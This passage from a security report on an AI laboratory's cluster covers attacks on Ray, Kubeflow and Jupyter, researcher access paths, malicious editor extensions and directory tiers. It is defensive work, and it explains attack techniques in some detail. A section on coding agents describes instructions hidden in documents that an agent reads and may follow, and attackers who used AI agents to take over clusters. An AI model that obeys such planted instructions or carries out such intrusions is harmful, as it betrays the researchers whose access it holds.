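Ray belongs in the compute zone because it doesn't separate the software that accepts jobs from the jobs. Putting it among the management servers would bring researchers' code into the management zone. MLflow doesn't schedule jobs, but both researchers and running jobs connect to it, and it may hold models, so it should have its own small zone, like the MQTT broker.

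### Exposure, misconfiguration and vulnerability

An interface is exposed if machines that don't need it can connect to it. Exposure to the whole internet is the extreme case, but a Kubernetes API server that accepts connections from every office laptop is exposed too. The remedy is to block the network route from machines that don't need access.

A misconfiguration is a setting that makes a system less safe than its design allows. For example, a researcher might switch off Jupyter's login to avoid pasting in a token. The server is then misconfigured, but an attacker can't use it if the network blocks the connection.

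A vulnerability is a flaw in the software, so following the instructions doesn't remove it. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reported in August that attackers were exploiting a critical vulnerability to make MLflow servers send web requests to internal addresses, and were stealing credentials and other secrets. Blocking internet access to the server would keep most attackers away, but only a corrected version of MLflow removes the flaw.

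Ray is hard to classify. For years it had no login, so an operator could follow the installation steps, change nothing and still give control of the cluster to anyone who could connect to it.

### Mining on Kubeflow and Jupyter

Microsoft described the first large campaign against Kubeflow in June 2020. That April, it had noticed the same suspicious container image on tens of Kubernetes clusters, most of which ran Kubeflow. The image contained a program for mining cryptocurrency with the victims' computing power. Kubeflow's dashboard was reachable only from inside the cluster by default, but some users had opened it to the internet for convenience, which let attackers start a notebook from any image they chose.

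In late May 2021, Microsoft saw attackers in a second campaign start mining jobs on many clusters at once, which suggested that they had prepared a list of targets. The attackers used official images of TensorFlow, a common machine learning library, so a check for unfamiliar images would not have caught them. They mined on both CPUs and GPUs. Microsoft reported stolen computing time in both campaigns but no stolen models.

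In March 2022, the security firm Aqua described an attacker who opened a terminal on one of its open decoy Jupyter servers and ran a program to encrypt the files. In October 2023, the security firm Cado described Qubitstrike, a campaign that mined cryptocurrency on exposed Jupyter servers and stole cloud credentials. Stolen credentials help an attacker move laterally more than mining or encrypting files does, because they may still work after the owner has closed the notebook.

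### ShadowRay

The attacks on Ray reached much larger machines. In March 2024, the security firm Oligo named the first campaign ShadowRay. According to Wiz, a cloud security company, attackers had been exploiting Ray since September 2023, and researchers had found hundreds of compromised clusters. The attackers ran cryptocurrency miners and stole secrets and data from AI workloads.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, by different attackers, that Oligo found in early November 2025 and that may have begun in September 2024. The attackers sent a small job to Ray servers across the internet, telling each one to contact an address they controlled, so they could see which servers had run the command. They then submitted larger jobs and used Ray's scheduler to run their program on every machine in the cluster, so they needed no further password or flaw to move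 between machines. When a job failed, they could read the errors in Ray's logs and correct the job.

The attackers limited their processor use to about 60% and hid their GPU use from Ray's dashboard, which showed 0%. GitLab removed their code repository on November 5. They had moved to GitHub by November 10, and when GitHub removed that repository a week later, they opened another account within two hours.

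One compromised cluster had more than a thousand active machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent. The invented laboratory has about as many machines, though not necessarily as many GPUs.

It is less clear how much the attackers stole besides computing time. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the attackers copied database passwords, but they establish only that the attackers could have taken models and source code. One server had mounted shared storage containing a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz say the archive expands to petabytes, which is implausible for model weights because it would require compression of more than 4,000 to 1. The access itself is plausible, since a job can often read the storage its server has mounted.

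### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

CVE-2023-48022, an entry in a public catalog of vulnerabilities, describes how Ray runs jobs from anyone who can connect to it. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) marks the entry as disputed. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* includes an objection from Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, that the software is meant only for a strictly controlled network.

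Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that Ray's missing login is neither a vulnerability nor a bug. Ray exists to run whatever code its users send, so anyone who can connect to the dashboard can already run a program, and a bug that lets them do so gives them no new power. Anyscale therefore places the security boundary outside the cluster and makes operators responsible for keeping untrusted machines from connecting. It had considered adding a login but feared that users would rely on it too much and neglect the network.

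Lumelsky and Elbaz argue that many users put Ray on the internet despite the warning, and that attackers find it there. Because Anyscale disputed the entry, no version of Ray counted as fixed, so a company that installed every update could still be open to attack. The researchers also warn that tools for scanning code and settings won't detect the problem, because Ray is working as designed. They conclude that calling the behavior a feature leaves users with a risk they may not know about.

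Both sides agree on how Ray works but disagree about who is responsible for a mistake that many users predictably make. Anyscale's argument is sound if everyone who can connect to Ray is allowed to run code, but in an ordinary company that condition fails as soon as one laptop on the same network has malware.

OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), an advisory in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes how a web page could attack a Ray server that had no connection to the internet. The attack starts when a developer opens a malicious page in Firefox or Safari. The page's domain name first points to the attacker's server and then switches to an internal address, a trick called DNS rebinding. The browser treats both as the same website, so it lets the page's script send a job to Ray. Ray tried to block requests from browsers by checking the User-Agent header, which identifies the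 browser, but scripts in Firefox and Safari could change that header.

The attack could run code on the developer's laptop or on a Ray server elsewhere in a private corporate network, without the attacker first installing anything on the laptop. Ray's documentation recommends viewing a remote dashboard through an encrypted SSH tunnel, which makes the dashboard available at a local address on the laptop. With an unpatched version of Ray, a malicious web page could probably have sent a job through the open tunnel to the cluster.

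Attackers have exploited the flaw, CVE-2025-62593. According to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*, CISA added it to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities on August 17, 2026, and gave federal agencies until August 20 to fix it. Version 2.52.0, which corrected the flaw, had been available since November 2025.

### What Ray changed

Although Anyscale rejected the CVE in 2023, it promised to add a login as an extra layer of defense. In March 2024 it released a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet. It added the login in Ray 2.52.0, almost two years after promising it. Saglam (2025) called the feature "opt-out" in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, but it was off by default. The security company Miggo lists that default as another vulnerability, CVE-2025-34351.

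Ray 2.59, released on October 2, 2026, turns the login on by default when a program starts a new cluster on a single machine. When operators start the first machine of a larger cluster from the command line, Ray turns the login on only if a token already exists, and otherwise prints a warning. According to Ray's documentation for version 2.61, the login is on by default for every cluster.

Many users will take time to upgrade. pepy.tech's download statistics page, *ray*, gives version 2.56.1 the largest share of the last quarter's downloads, at 14%, and that version leaves the login off unless someone enables it. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly.

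Ray's login is also fairly basic. Everyone on a cluster uses the same token, which never expires, and by default Ray stores it unencrypted in a file in the user's home directory. The token keeps out strangers on the internet, but an attacker who controls a researcher's laptop can copy it. Ray can't tell the people using the token apart, so it can't distinguish the attacker from the researcher.

Anyscale's original advice therefore still applies. Ray's *Security* page says the token doesn't replace a controlled network. It also says Ray doesn't isolate the jobs on a cluster from one another or limit what individual developers can do there. It tells operators to use separate clusters for work that needs separation. If the laboratory put its experiments and main training run on one Ray cluster, any researcher could interfere with the main run.

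### Gateways and automated attacks in 2026

During 2026, attackers also targeted the software that connects AI models to other services. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to many companies' models and holds the keys for them, in which the attackers harvested credentials and mined cryptocurrency. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports similar attacks on decoys Wiz had set up, including decoys of MCP servers, which give AI models access to outside tools. Attacks on decoys are good evidence that attackers are looking for these services, but they don't show how many real ones the attackers have entered.

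An attacker can turn a small foothold inside a cluster into control of all of it. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks*, describe an operator who used AI agents to attack more than a dozen organizations between late October and mid-November, though they are more confident about linking some of the attacks to this operator than others. At one organization, the operator stole a token from an application's pod. Kubernetes issues such tokens so that programs can call its API server, and this one allowed its holder to create privileged pods.

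The operator created a pod that could read a server's entire disk and used it to collect the tokens of every other program on that server. One token gave access to the secrets of Argo CD, a tool that installs software on the cluster, and those secrets gave the operator full control. Meanwhile, the operator copied private code repositories and the secrets available to the organization's build system.

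The agents did little to hide their activity and even labeled their own pods and workspaces "pentest". Wiz's tools detected the new privileged containers, but the attack still succeeded because no one stopped it in time. A laboratory that relies on monitoring its control plane would have to respond as fast as an automated attacker acts.

### What internet scans count

The most quoted figure for Ray is the number of servers on the internet, which Lumelsky and Elbaz give as over 200,000 in one part of their report and more than 230,000 in another. Their earlier research found a few thousand. In a caption, they describe the rise as tenfold, which would imply a starting point of at least 20,000 rather than a few thousand. The figures come partly from Shodan, a search engine that connects to addresses across the internet and records the responses.

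An internet scan for exposed dashboards counts responses, so its total can differ from the number of clusters or victims. A cluster of a thousand machines may have one dashboard and appear once, while a single dashboard with several addresses appears several times. Cloud companies also reassign addresses, so a scan that runs for weeks can count the same server at both its old and new addresses. Unless the scanner tests for a login, a dashboard that requires a token may return much the same response as an open one.

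Lumelsky and Elbaz say that the total includes some decoys but don't estimate how many. In Moore's scan of BMCs, about a third of the devices were suspected decoys. The share could be higher for Ray, because some decoys imitate many services, and these can easily outnumber the real servers of a less common product. The safest reading is that many apparent Ray servers are on the internet and an unknown fraction are real and open.

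Counts also change meaning as people repeat them. The Next Web describes the 230,000 as servers scanned in the ShadowRay campaign, but Oligo counted servers exposed to the internet. Evidence from compromised machines is stronger. Oligo saw the attackers' jobs in Ray's logs, and GitLab and GitHub removed the code. Oligo and Wiz sell products that detect such attacks, which is a reason to be careful with their totals but little reason to doubt the individual cases.

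The published accounts of the Kubeflow, Jupyter and Ray campaigns don't name a leading AI laboratory as a victim. This is probably partly because such laboratories have security teams and keep their main clusters off the internet. The attackers were also mostly looking for computing power and credentials, and took whatever was open. But most of the accounts don't name any victims, and a cryptocurrency miner that uses every processor is much easier to notice than someone copying a file. The accounts are therefore useful for understanding how attackers use an open console, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens at leading laboratories. For an attacker who already controls a researcher's laptop, whether the office network can reach the console matters more than whether the internet can.

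### Placing consoles and interfaces

The laboratory should let people reach web consoles only through a gateway in the access zone. The gateway would check the user and the device, then give each researcher access only to the consoles for their own projects. This is especially useful for Ray and MLflow, whose built-in logins are weak or optional.

The gateway needs a new conduit to the dashboards in the compute zone, and only the gateway should be able to use it. If the whole access zone could use the conduit, anyone logged in to a login server could connect to another project's Ray cluster without passing the gateway's checks.

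The programming interfaces should stay closed to the office network, as in the laboratory's table of conduits. Researchers lose some convenience, because tools on their laptops can't submit jobs directly. But an attacker on an office laptop can't test those interfaces for flaws, and a web page in a researcher's browser can't reach them by DNS rebinding.

Running jobs need limits too, since the attack that McCarthy and Ramati describe began inside a pod. Kubernetes gives every pod a token by default, but most training jobs never use it, so the laboratory can switch this off for them. Some jobs do need a token, such as a Ray cluster on Kubernetes that may add machines when its workload grows. The cluster's token should work only within its own project, and Kubernetes should reject any request made with it for a privileged pod, which would have stopped the operator's second step.

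Some suppliers now provide some of these protections. Anyscale lists built-in network rules, automatic encryption certificates and role-based logins in version 1.7 of KubeRay, the software that runs Ray on Kubernetes. Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform applies network isolation and authentication to Ray clusters by default. Role-based logins are the most useful addition for the laboratory because, unlike a shared token, they can give each researcher different permissions.

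Slurm is harder to separate from its jobs. A program on each GPU server has to report to the Slurm controller, and researchers' jobs run on the same server with the same network address. A firewall at the zone's border can't distinguish their traffic, so it has to let both connect. The laboratory then depends on Slurm's authentication, which fails if a job gains root and reads the shared key.

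## How researchers reach the cluster from their laptops

The laboratory's table of conduits lists one route from a researcher's laptop into the cluster, an SSH login to a server in the access zone. The gateway for web consoles adds a second. How useful either route is to an attacker depends on the software at both ends.

The security of a researcher's connection to the cluster depends partly on where code runs, where data is stored and where credentials are kept. Where code runs matters because a program can steal or damage only what its machine and account can reach. Stored data includes any copy on a disk, such as a download, but not text that only appears on a screen. Credentials include session cookies as well as passwords and keys. A browser stores a session cookie after a login and sends it with each later request so that the user doesn't have to log in again.

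During a live session, an attacker who controls a researcher's laptop can act through the connection the researcher has opened. After the session ends, the attacker still controls the laptop but needs a way to reconnect. If they have copied keys or cookies, they may be able to connect from their own computer, even after the laboratory has wiped the laptop.

### SSH and remote editors

With plain SSH, the researcher keeps a private key on the laptop, and the login server holds the matching public key. The laptop proves it has the private key, and the server starts a command line under the researcher's account. Commands run on the login server, and the researcher submits jobs from there to the GPU servers. Files stay in the cluster unless the researcher copies them out, which takes one command.

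NERSC's *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA)* describes a stricter version at a US supercomputing center. Users enter a password and a six-digit code from a phone app to get a key, which by default lets them log in for 24 hours without entering anything else. The key is an ordinary file on the laptop, so malware can copy it. A key stolen at a random time would work for another 12 hours on average, but malware that stayed on the laptop could copy the next day's key as well.

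SSH keys that don't expire are more dangerous than keys that do. In 2020, attackers broke into several European supercomputing centers. Incident responders quoted by Infosecurity Magazine described one attacker "hopping from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials". VSC's *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020) announced that a Flemish center would revoke every public key users had uploaded before that date, even though it had found nothing abnormal on its own clusters.

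A hardware token that requires a touch at each login keeps malware from copying the key, but it may not protect a connection that is already open. OpenBSD's *ssh_config*, the manual for the usual SSH client, describes a setting that lets several sessions share one connection, so only the first has to log in. Another setting can keep the connection open in the background indefinitely after the researcher closes the window. *SSH ControlMaster Socket Abuse*, an entry in a security company's list of weaknesses, warns that an attacker on the laptop can use such a connection to run commands on the server without credentials. The server would normally record only the researcher's login.

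The attacker could also use a single session to add their own public key to the list of accepted keys in the researcher's home directory on the cluster. They could then still log in after the laptop was replaced. The laboratory can prevent this by keeping the list where users can't edit it.

Many researchers prefer to work in a code editor that runs on their laptop and connects to the cluster. Microsoft's *Remote Development using SSH* describes how VS Code, a widely used editor, does this. The editor opens an SSH connection and installs a program called VS Code Server on the remote machine. The laptop displays the window, while most extensions (add-ons) run on the remote machine, where the files are. According to Microsoft's *Remote Development FAQ*, VS Code Server runs as the user who logged in, so it has no privileges beyond that user's.

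The source code often ends up on the laptop, though it doesn't have to. Microsoft suggests rsync, a copying tool, for people who want to use local programs on remote files, and this leaves a complete copy on the laptop. The SSH key is there too, so an attacker who compromises the laptop gets everything that plain SSH would provide. The attacker could also add an extension to the list in the editor's settings of those to install on every server it connects to, including the cluster.

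### Hosted notebooks and virtual desktops

A hosted notebook needs only a browser on the laptop. The researcher logs in at the gateway, which sets a cookie in the browser. The gateway then passes the researcher's commands to a notebook server in the compute zone and returns the results as a web page. Coder's *code-server Documentation* describes a product that offers VS Code the same way. The laptop holds no SSH key, and files stay on the cluster unless someone downloads them.

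This design does very little to limit an attacker during a live session. Most notebooks can run any program, and Jupyter also offers a terminal, so the attacker can do roughly what they could over SSH. Closing the browser tab usually leaves the notebook running, and an attacker who returns with a valid cookie may find data still loaded in its memory. However, the laboratory can end the session centrally, and it can require a certificate whose private key is in the laptop's security chip, so that a copied cookie is useless on another computer. These protections work only if the gateway is the only way in, since an attacker doesn't need a cookie to use a notebook left open to the internet. CondaTainer, a tool for running software on clusters, includes a browser-based editor whose password is blank by default.

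With a virtual desktop, even the browser and editor run on a remote machine. The laptop sends keystrokes and mouse movements and receives pictures of the screen. The researcher's cluster keys can stay on the remote desktop, so the laptop needs only the credentials for logging in to that desktop.

An attacker can still watch the screen and type, and can also copy data out through the screen image. Suppose a program on the remote desktop displayed a file as a grid of black and white squares, each four pixels wide, on a 1920 by 1080 screen. At ten images per second, it would send about 1.3 megabits per second. A 100-megabyte collection of source code would take about 10 minutes to copy. The 71-gigabyte copy of the laboratory's model would take about five days, during which someone could notice the flickering screen. A virtual desktop therefore protects large models much better than research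 secrets.

A virtual desktop loses some of its benefits if the laboratory leaves an easier route to the cluster open. NERSC's virtual desktop, ThinLinc, accepts the same SSH keys as NERSC's ordinary logins, so an attacker who copied a key could bypass the desktop and log in by SSH.

| | SSH | Remote editor | Hosted notebook | Virtual desktop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where code runs | Cluster | Cluster, with some extensions on the laptop | Cluster, with page scripts in the browser | Remote desktop and cluster |
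| Where data comes to rest | Cluster, plus files the researcher copies | Cluster, plus files the researcher copies | Cluster, plus downloads | Remote desktop and cluster, plus files sent through shared drives |
| Where credentials live | SSH key on the laptop | SSH key on the laptop | Cookie in the browser | Desktop login on the laptop, cluster keys on the desktop |
| Attacker during a live session | Runs commands and copies files as the researcher | Runs commands, copies files and installs extensions on the cluster | Runs code and downloads files as the researcher | Watches and types as the researcher, and copies slowly through the screen |
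| Attacker after it ends | Logs in with the key or reuses an open connection | Logs in with the key or reuses an open connection | Reopens the notebook while the cookie is valid | Reconnects if the laptop has saved the login |
| Attacker with only stolen keys or cookies | Logs in from another computer until the key expires | Logs in from another computer until the key expires | Uses the notebook until the session ends, unless the gateway checks the device | Opens the desktop if the stolen login is enough |

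### Clipboards, files and forwarded ports

Virtual desktops often share a clipboard with the laptop, so text copied on one can be pasted on the other. An attacker can use this to take data faster than by reading the screen. The laboratory can allow text to move only toward the cluster, which still lets researchers paste in an error message or a line of code they found on the web. Malware on the laptop could replace the copied text with a command, but it could already type commands into the desktop without the clipboard.

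Shared drives are worse because they make a folder on the laptop appear on the remote desktop, so whole files can cross. In ThinLinc, they use SSH port forwarding, which carries other connections inside the encrypted one. An older ThinLinc guide, *Disabling port forwarding*, explains that turning off one direction of forwarding also disables drives, printers and sound.

Researchers use port forwarding for ordinary work, such as viewing a Ray dashboard. Dynamic forwarding, a more general form, lets the laptop send connections through the login server to any address the server can reach. An attacker can therefore probe machines inside the cluster using their own tools on the laptop.

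OpenBSD's server manual, *sshd_config*, warns that disabling SSH forwarding doesn't improve security while users have a command line, because they can run their own forwarding programs. Restricting connections at the border of the access zone works better. In the laboratory's design, a login server can connect only to the scheduler and the home directories, so the attacker can't use forwarding to reach a BMC.

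A server that gives users no general command line can enforce stricter rules. NLR, a US national laboratory, has an SSH gateway for remote users that doesn't permit tunneling, graphical programs or file transfers. The lab directs users to a VPN for those tasks.

### Tunnels from inside the cluster

Code editors can now connect to the cluster without SSH logins or the laboratory's gateway. The researcher runs one command on a machine in the cluster. According to Microsoft's *Developing with Remote Tunnels*, that machine then makes an outbound connection to a relay service in Microsoft's cloud. An editor anywhere on the internet can reach the machine through the relay if its user signs in to the same GitHub or Microsoft account.

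The tunnel doesn't need an open port on the machine, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop it. A stolen GitHub session may be enough to run code in the cluster, even if the laboratory has revoked the researcher's SSH key. The tunnel can also run as a background service and keep running after the researcher's session ends.

VCU, a university in Virginia, publishes instructions for its researchers on using VS Code tunnels, and CondaTainer can set up a tunnel directly to a compute server. According to MITRE's *Operation Digital Eye*, intruders have also created VS Code tunnels and controlled their targets through the browser version of the editor.

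The laboratory's GPU servers have no conduit to the internet, so a tunnel started on one of them should fail. An exception, such as permission to download software from any website, could let it through. The laboratory could keep an exception for GitHub and still block Microsoft's relay, which uses different addresses. Staff can also search for a file that the editor creates when someone opens a tunnel, which is listed in MITRE's *Remote Access Tools*. Blocking one company's relay leaves the others reachable, so a short list of permitted destinations is safer than a list of forbidden ones.

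### Malicious extensions

An editor extension can do anything the editor can. Microsoft's *Extension runtime security* says this includes reading files, making network requests and starting other programs. *Developers Are Victims Too* (2024) analyzed 52,880 VS Code extensions and found suspicious behavior in 5.6% of them. Such behavior isn't proof of malice, but it could leak code or personal information.

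A trusted extension can also become malicious through a single update. *Postmortem* (Hsu, 2026) describes how an attacker compromised Nx Console, an extension for managing large software projects. The attacker stole a contributor's GitHub token through a malicious software package and, a week later, used the contributor's identity to publish an altered version, which passed Microsoft's automated checks.

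The altered version collected SSH private keys, cloud credentials and GitHub tokens, and could read the contents of a password manager if its command-line session was open. A maintainer removed it from Microsoft's marketplace about 17 minutes after the upload. It stayed on a second marketplace for 36 minutes. Microsoft counted 28 installations, but the maintainers' data showed about 6,000 activations. They hadn't reconciled the figures when Hsu wrote.

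GitHub reported in its *Investigation update* (2026) that a poisoned extension on one employee's device had led to the theft of internal code. It said the attacker's claim of about 3,800 repositories was consistent with its findings so far. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security identified the extension as Nx Console.

With a remote editor, most extensions run on the server, where they can read the researcher's files and submit jobs. A harmful extension may therefore do damage without compromising the laptop. The zone's firewall does not detect it because it arrives over an approved connection and runs under an approved account.

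Microsoft lets organizations specify which extensions staff may install. Such a list would not have stopped the altered Nx Console at a company that had already approved the extension, unless the company also approved each version separately. It would have worked better to copy approved extensions to the laboratory's own server and wait seven days before releasing updates, because this version would have been removed long before it was due to reach researchers. The laboratory would need a way to release security fixes sooner.

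It should also test that the package manager enforces the delay on new packages. The project in which the contributor installed the malicious package required packages to be at least seven days old, and this one was 77 minutes old. The project's version of the package manager didn't support the setting and silently ignored it.

### When the server attacks the laptop

The conduit between the office and the login server allows connections to be opened in only one direction, but an attack can travel back through an open connection. Calif's *Vibe Hacking* describes a security test in which the testers had taken over a server that was supposed to be completely isolated. A developer was connected to it with Cursor, an editor based on VS Code. A malicious extension on the server could make the editor open a terminal on the developer's own machine and type commands into it, which gave the testers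 a path into the company's internal network.

The method worked with default settings in both editors. Microsoft warns on the extension's page that a compromised server could run code on the user's machine, and Calif reports that Microsoft suggested it would not change the design. Calif wants the editor to prompt the user before a remote extension opens a local terminal or types into one.

One compromised login server could therefore spread an attack to the laptop of every researcher connected to it with such an editor. If an administrator edits files there this way, the attacker may gain access to a laptop with far greater permissions.

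SSH has a similar weakness if researchers turn on agent forwarding. The agent is a program on the laptop that holds keys and uses them on request, and forwarding lets the remote server make those requests. OpenBSD's manual cautions that anyone who can bypass file permissions on the server can use the agent too. They can't copy the keys, but they can log in elsewhere as the researcher while the connection lasts. Forwarding is off by default, but NERSC's suggested configuration turns it on. The laboratory should leave it off. Researchers who need to reach one server through another should use SSH's jump feature, which keeps the keys on the laptop.

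Hosted notebooks and virtual desktops are safer in this respect. The browser's sandbox stops a notebook's web page from starting programs on the laptop, and a virtual desktop client mainly displays images of the remote screen. To attack the laptop, someone would have to find a flaw in the browser or the client, whereas Calif's method used the editor's ordinary features.

### Coding agents with a researcher's permissions

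A coding agent is a program in which an AI model edits files and runs commands to complete a task. If a researcher starts one in an ordinary terminal, it runs with their permissions, so it can read their SSH key and submit jobs. The cluster can't distinguish the agent's commands from the researcher's.

An attacker can exploit this without controlling the laptop. They could hide instructions in a document or code that the agent reads, and the agent might follow them. They can also tamper with the agent's software. The Hacker News (2026) reported five malicious packages that installed a backdoor in sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to the security company StepSecurity, the altered Nx Console also looked for Claude Code's configuration file.

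GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions* recommends running agents in containers with access only to the files they need, separate credentials and a restricted network. This works well on a laptop if the researcher keeps their SSH key out of the container. Calif found that developers increasingly run agents on remote servers to protect their own machines. A vulnerable editor makes that protection weaker than they think, and in an AI laboratory, running the agent remotely also moves it closer to the checkpoints.

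The laboratory could give each agent its own account on the cluster, limited to one project and valid for one day. The logs would then distinguish the agent's actions from the researcher's, and staff could cut off the agent without locking out the researcher. However, an agent doing useful research often needs most of the researcher's access to that project. For work on the main model, the laboratory would have to decide whether to let an agent read the weights at all.

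### Friction and workarounds

Strict access controls take up researchers' time, which security staff can easily overlook. If typing a password and a code takes 15 seconds and a researcher opens 40 connections a day, the logins take 10 minutes a day. Virtual desktops add a delay to every keystroke when the network is slow, and a blocked clipboard can turn a two-second paste into several minutes of retyping. Published measurements of the total time lost are scarce, and Anthropic's roadmap includes no results from its trial of isolated environments.

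The argument against strict controls is that staff will get around them, sometimes leaving the laboratory less secure than a milder rule would. For example, sshproxy-rust, a tool for NERSC users, stores both the user's password and the secret that generates the six-digit codes, so the laptop can obtain a new SSH key without the phone. An attacker who steals both can also obtain a key. NERSC's own instructions list password managers that can hold both, although these normally encrypt what they store.

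Some shortcuts around repeated logins appear in official guidance. The University of Sheffield's *Tips for working with MFA* suggests reusing an open connection to avoid further logins. It also says that users can reach shared research folders directly from their own computers without multi-factor authentication. These examples show that people look for ways around repeated logins, but not how many do so or how often attackers benefit.

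The best response to workarounds is to remove friction that adds little security. NERSC's 24-hour key replaces 40 logins with one, and users who need a longer-lived key for automated work can apply for one, subject to review. Cloud providers offer a similar compromise for tunnels. Microsoft's *Secure Dev Tunnel access with conditional policies* explains how a company can let staff connect an editor to Microsoft's cloud workstations through a tunnel and control who may use it. Other workarounds must be blocked technically. A researcher can't start a tunnel from a server with no route to the internet, or copy the secret from a hardware token that never reveals it.

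Secure research environments for health data have dealt with a similar conflict. Many let researchers analyze patient records only on a virtual desktop and have staff check results before releasing them. Researchers can then analyze the data fairly freely and face most of the restrictions when they export results. This suits medical statistics, where the output may be a few tables. AI researchers produce far more code, logs and model outputs than staff could read, so the laboratory would have to manually review only unusual or large transfers and rely on automatic limits for the rest.

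The laboratory can use different designs for different groups. Researchers running small experiments could keep their editors and short-lived SSH keys but have access only to the sub-zone for experiments. Those who work with the main model could use a virtual desktop with no outbound clipboard or shared drives, and the servers behind it would refuse SSH from laptops. Administrators should connect through a jump server (bastion), and their privileges should expire after a set time.

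## Separate identities and administration tiers

A jump server usually checks whether someone is an administrator against a directory, the database that holds an organization's accounts, passwords and groups. Other systems also use the directory to confirm who is logging in. Many offices use Microsoft's Active Directory, which runs on their own servers, or Entra ID, its cloud counterpart. An organization may want to use its office directory for the cluster as well, since everyone already has an account there.

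### Why one directory joins two zones

The case against sharing a directory has three premises.

1. The cluster gives administrator rights to any account that the directory lists as a cluster administrator.
2. Whoever administers the directory can add an account to that list, or reset the password of someone already on it.
3. The firewall lets cluster administrators connect, because they have work to do.

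Whoever administers the directory can therefore take control of the cluster over a connection the firewall permits. If the cluster runs in the laboratory's cloud organization, whoever administers that organization can also take control of it.

A second login factor gives little protection against a directory administrator, who can usually register a new phone or token for any account. Limiting where administrators can connect from is more effective, provided the office directory doesn't control the machines they use. The laboratory's firewall accepts administrators only from a few dedicated workstations, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to connect. But if those workstations take their logins and settings from the office directory, its administrator can install a program on one of them and connect from there.

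### Tiers

An administration tier is a class of systems and accounts that only members of the same tier, or a more trusted one, may control. Tiers exist because a system is only as safe as the systems and accounts that can control it.

Anyone who can reset a server administrator's password, install software on the server or restore its files from a backup controls that server, even without an administrator account of their own. Control also passes along a chain. If a help desk clerk can reset the password of the engineer who runs the backup software, and that software can overwrite any file on the directory server, then the clerk's laptop is as sensitive as the directory, although a network diagram wouldn't show this.

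To assign tiers, the laboratory can start from the checkpoint store and list everything that controls it, then everything that controls those systems, until the list stops growing. If an office system is on the list, the laboratory has to either protect that system to the same standard as the checkpoints or remove its control over them.

Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges* divides a company's Windows systems into three tiers. Tier 0 covers the directory and its administrators, tier 1 the company's servers, and tier 2 the staff's workstations. Directory administrators can't log on to servers or workstations, and server administrators can't log on to workstations, so someone who does two of these jobs needs two accounts.

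Administration tiers keep the most powerful accounts off the least important machines because logging on can leave reusable credentials in a computer's memory. An attacker who controls a researcher's laptop could break something on it, wait for a directory administrator to log on and fix it, and copy the administrator's credentials. If only a workstation administrator can log on, the attacker gets an account that works on other laptops but not on the directory.

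### The administrative forest and its replacement

Microsoft used to recommend going further, with a separate forest (a complete installation of Active Directory) for administration. Microsoft's *Implement ESAE forests* describes keeping ordinary users in the existing forest and moving only the privileged accounts to the new one, where the organization could apply stricter rules to them.

Microsoft's *Enhanced Security Admin Environment* now calls this a legacy design that suits only exceptional cases, mainly isolated sites that can't use cloud services. Microsoft developed it more than ten years ago for companies that ran their own servers. It protects the administrators of those servers' directory but not cloud administrators or other sensitive users, and it is complicated and expensive to run. Microsoft still operates a similar architecture itself, citing the "extreme security requirements"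 of providing cloud services.

An AI laboratory that expects a state to try to steal its model is more like those exceptions than an ordinary company. Microsoft's change of advice is therefore a weak argument against a second directory for the cluster, though its warning about complexity still applies.

The enterprise access model replaced these tiers. Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture* divides systems into a control plane, which decides who gets access, a management plane, which configures and runs systems, and a data and workload plane, which holds applications and data. Tier 0 became the control plane, and tier 1 was the basis for the other two planes. Tier 2 became the paths by which users, applications and AI agents get in. According to an earlier version of the document, *Enterprise access model*, lower planes must not be able to control higher ones. Slurm and Kubernetes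 would belong to Microsoft's management plane, although engineers call such software a control plane.

This model covers cloud services and automated accounts, which the tiers largely left out. But in Microsoft's version, the control plane runs in Microsoft's cloud, which a cluster with no internet connection can't use. The laboratory could follow the newer model in the office and run a small, separate directory with tiers inside the cluster.

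### Three arrangements for the laboratory

Suppose the attacker has moved on from the researcher's laptop and stolen an office administrator's account, which might belong to a laptop technician or to someone who administers the whole office directory. The table shows what each account would give the attacker if the laboratory enforces its tiers properly.

| Arrangement | Laptop technician's account | Office directory administrator's account |
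|---|---|---|
| One directory with tiers | Office laptops, and cluster sessions that researchers open from them | The office and the whole cluster |
| Second directory that accepts office logins | The same | The office, and every cluster account that uses an office login |
| Second directory with its own accounts and devices | Office laptops, none of which connects to the cluster | The office, but no cluster account |

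When the zones share one directory, administration tiers are a good defense against the theft of a technician's account, but they do nothing if an attacker gets the directory administrator's account, which is in the top tier.

A separate cluster directory that accepts office logins is popular because nobody has to remember another password. When a researcher logs in, the office directory sends the cluster a signed statement of who they are. The office directory's administrator can't edit the cluster's permissions directly, but can reset a cluster administrator's office password, log in as that person and change the permissions. If the cluster's administrators use office logins, this arrangement is therefore hardly safer than a single directory.

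Separate accounts add little protection unless administrators also use separate devices. If administrators typed their cluster passwords on office laptops, an attacker with the technician's account could install a program to record the passwords. Even with separate devices, an attacker who controls the office systems can read the administrators' email, send them convincing messages in their colleagues' names and tamper with code before it reaches the cluster.

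Researchers who run small experiments could use their office logins, while administrators and anyone who can read the main model would have separate accounts and devices. The cluster must then refuse office logins for any privileged role, including roles that somebody adds later for convenience.

### A test application with corporate rights

Separate directories don't help if something in one can control the other. Microsoft's cloud gives each organization a separate directory, called a tenant, and a large company may have many. In an attack that Microsoft detected on January 12, 2024, a Russian intelligence group known as Midnight Blizzard got into an old test tenant. The group tried a few likely passwords on a small number of accounts and guessed the password to one that had no second login factor.

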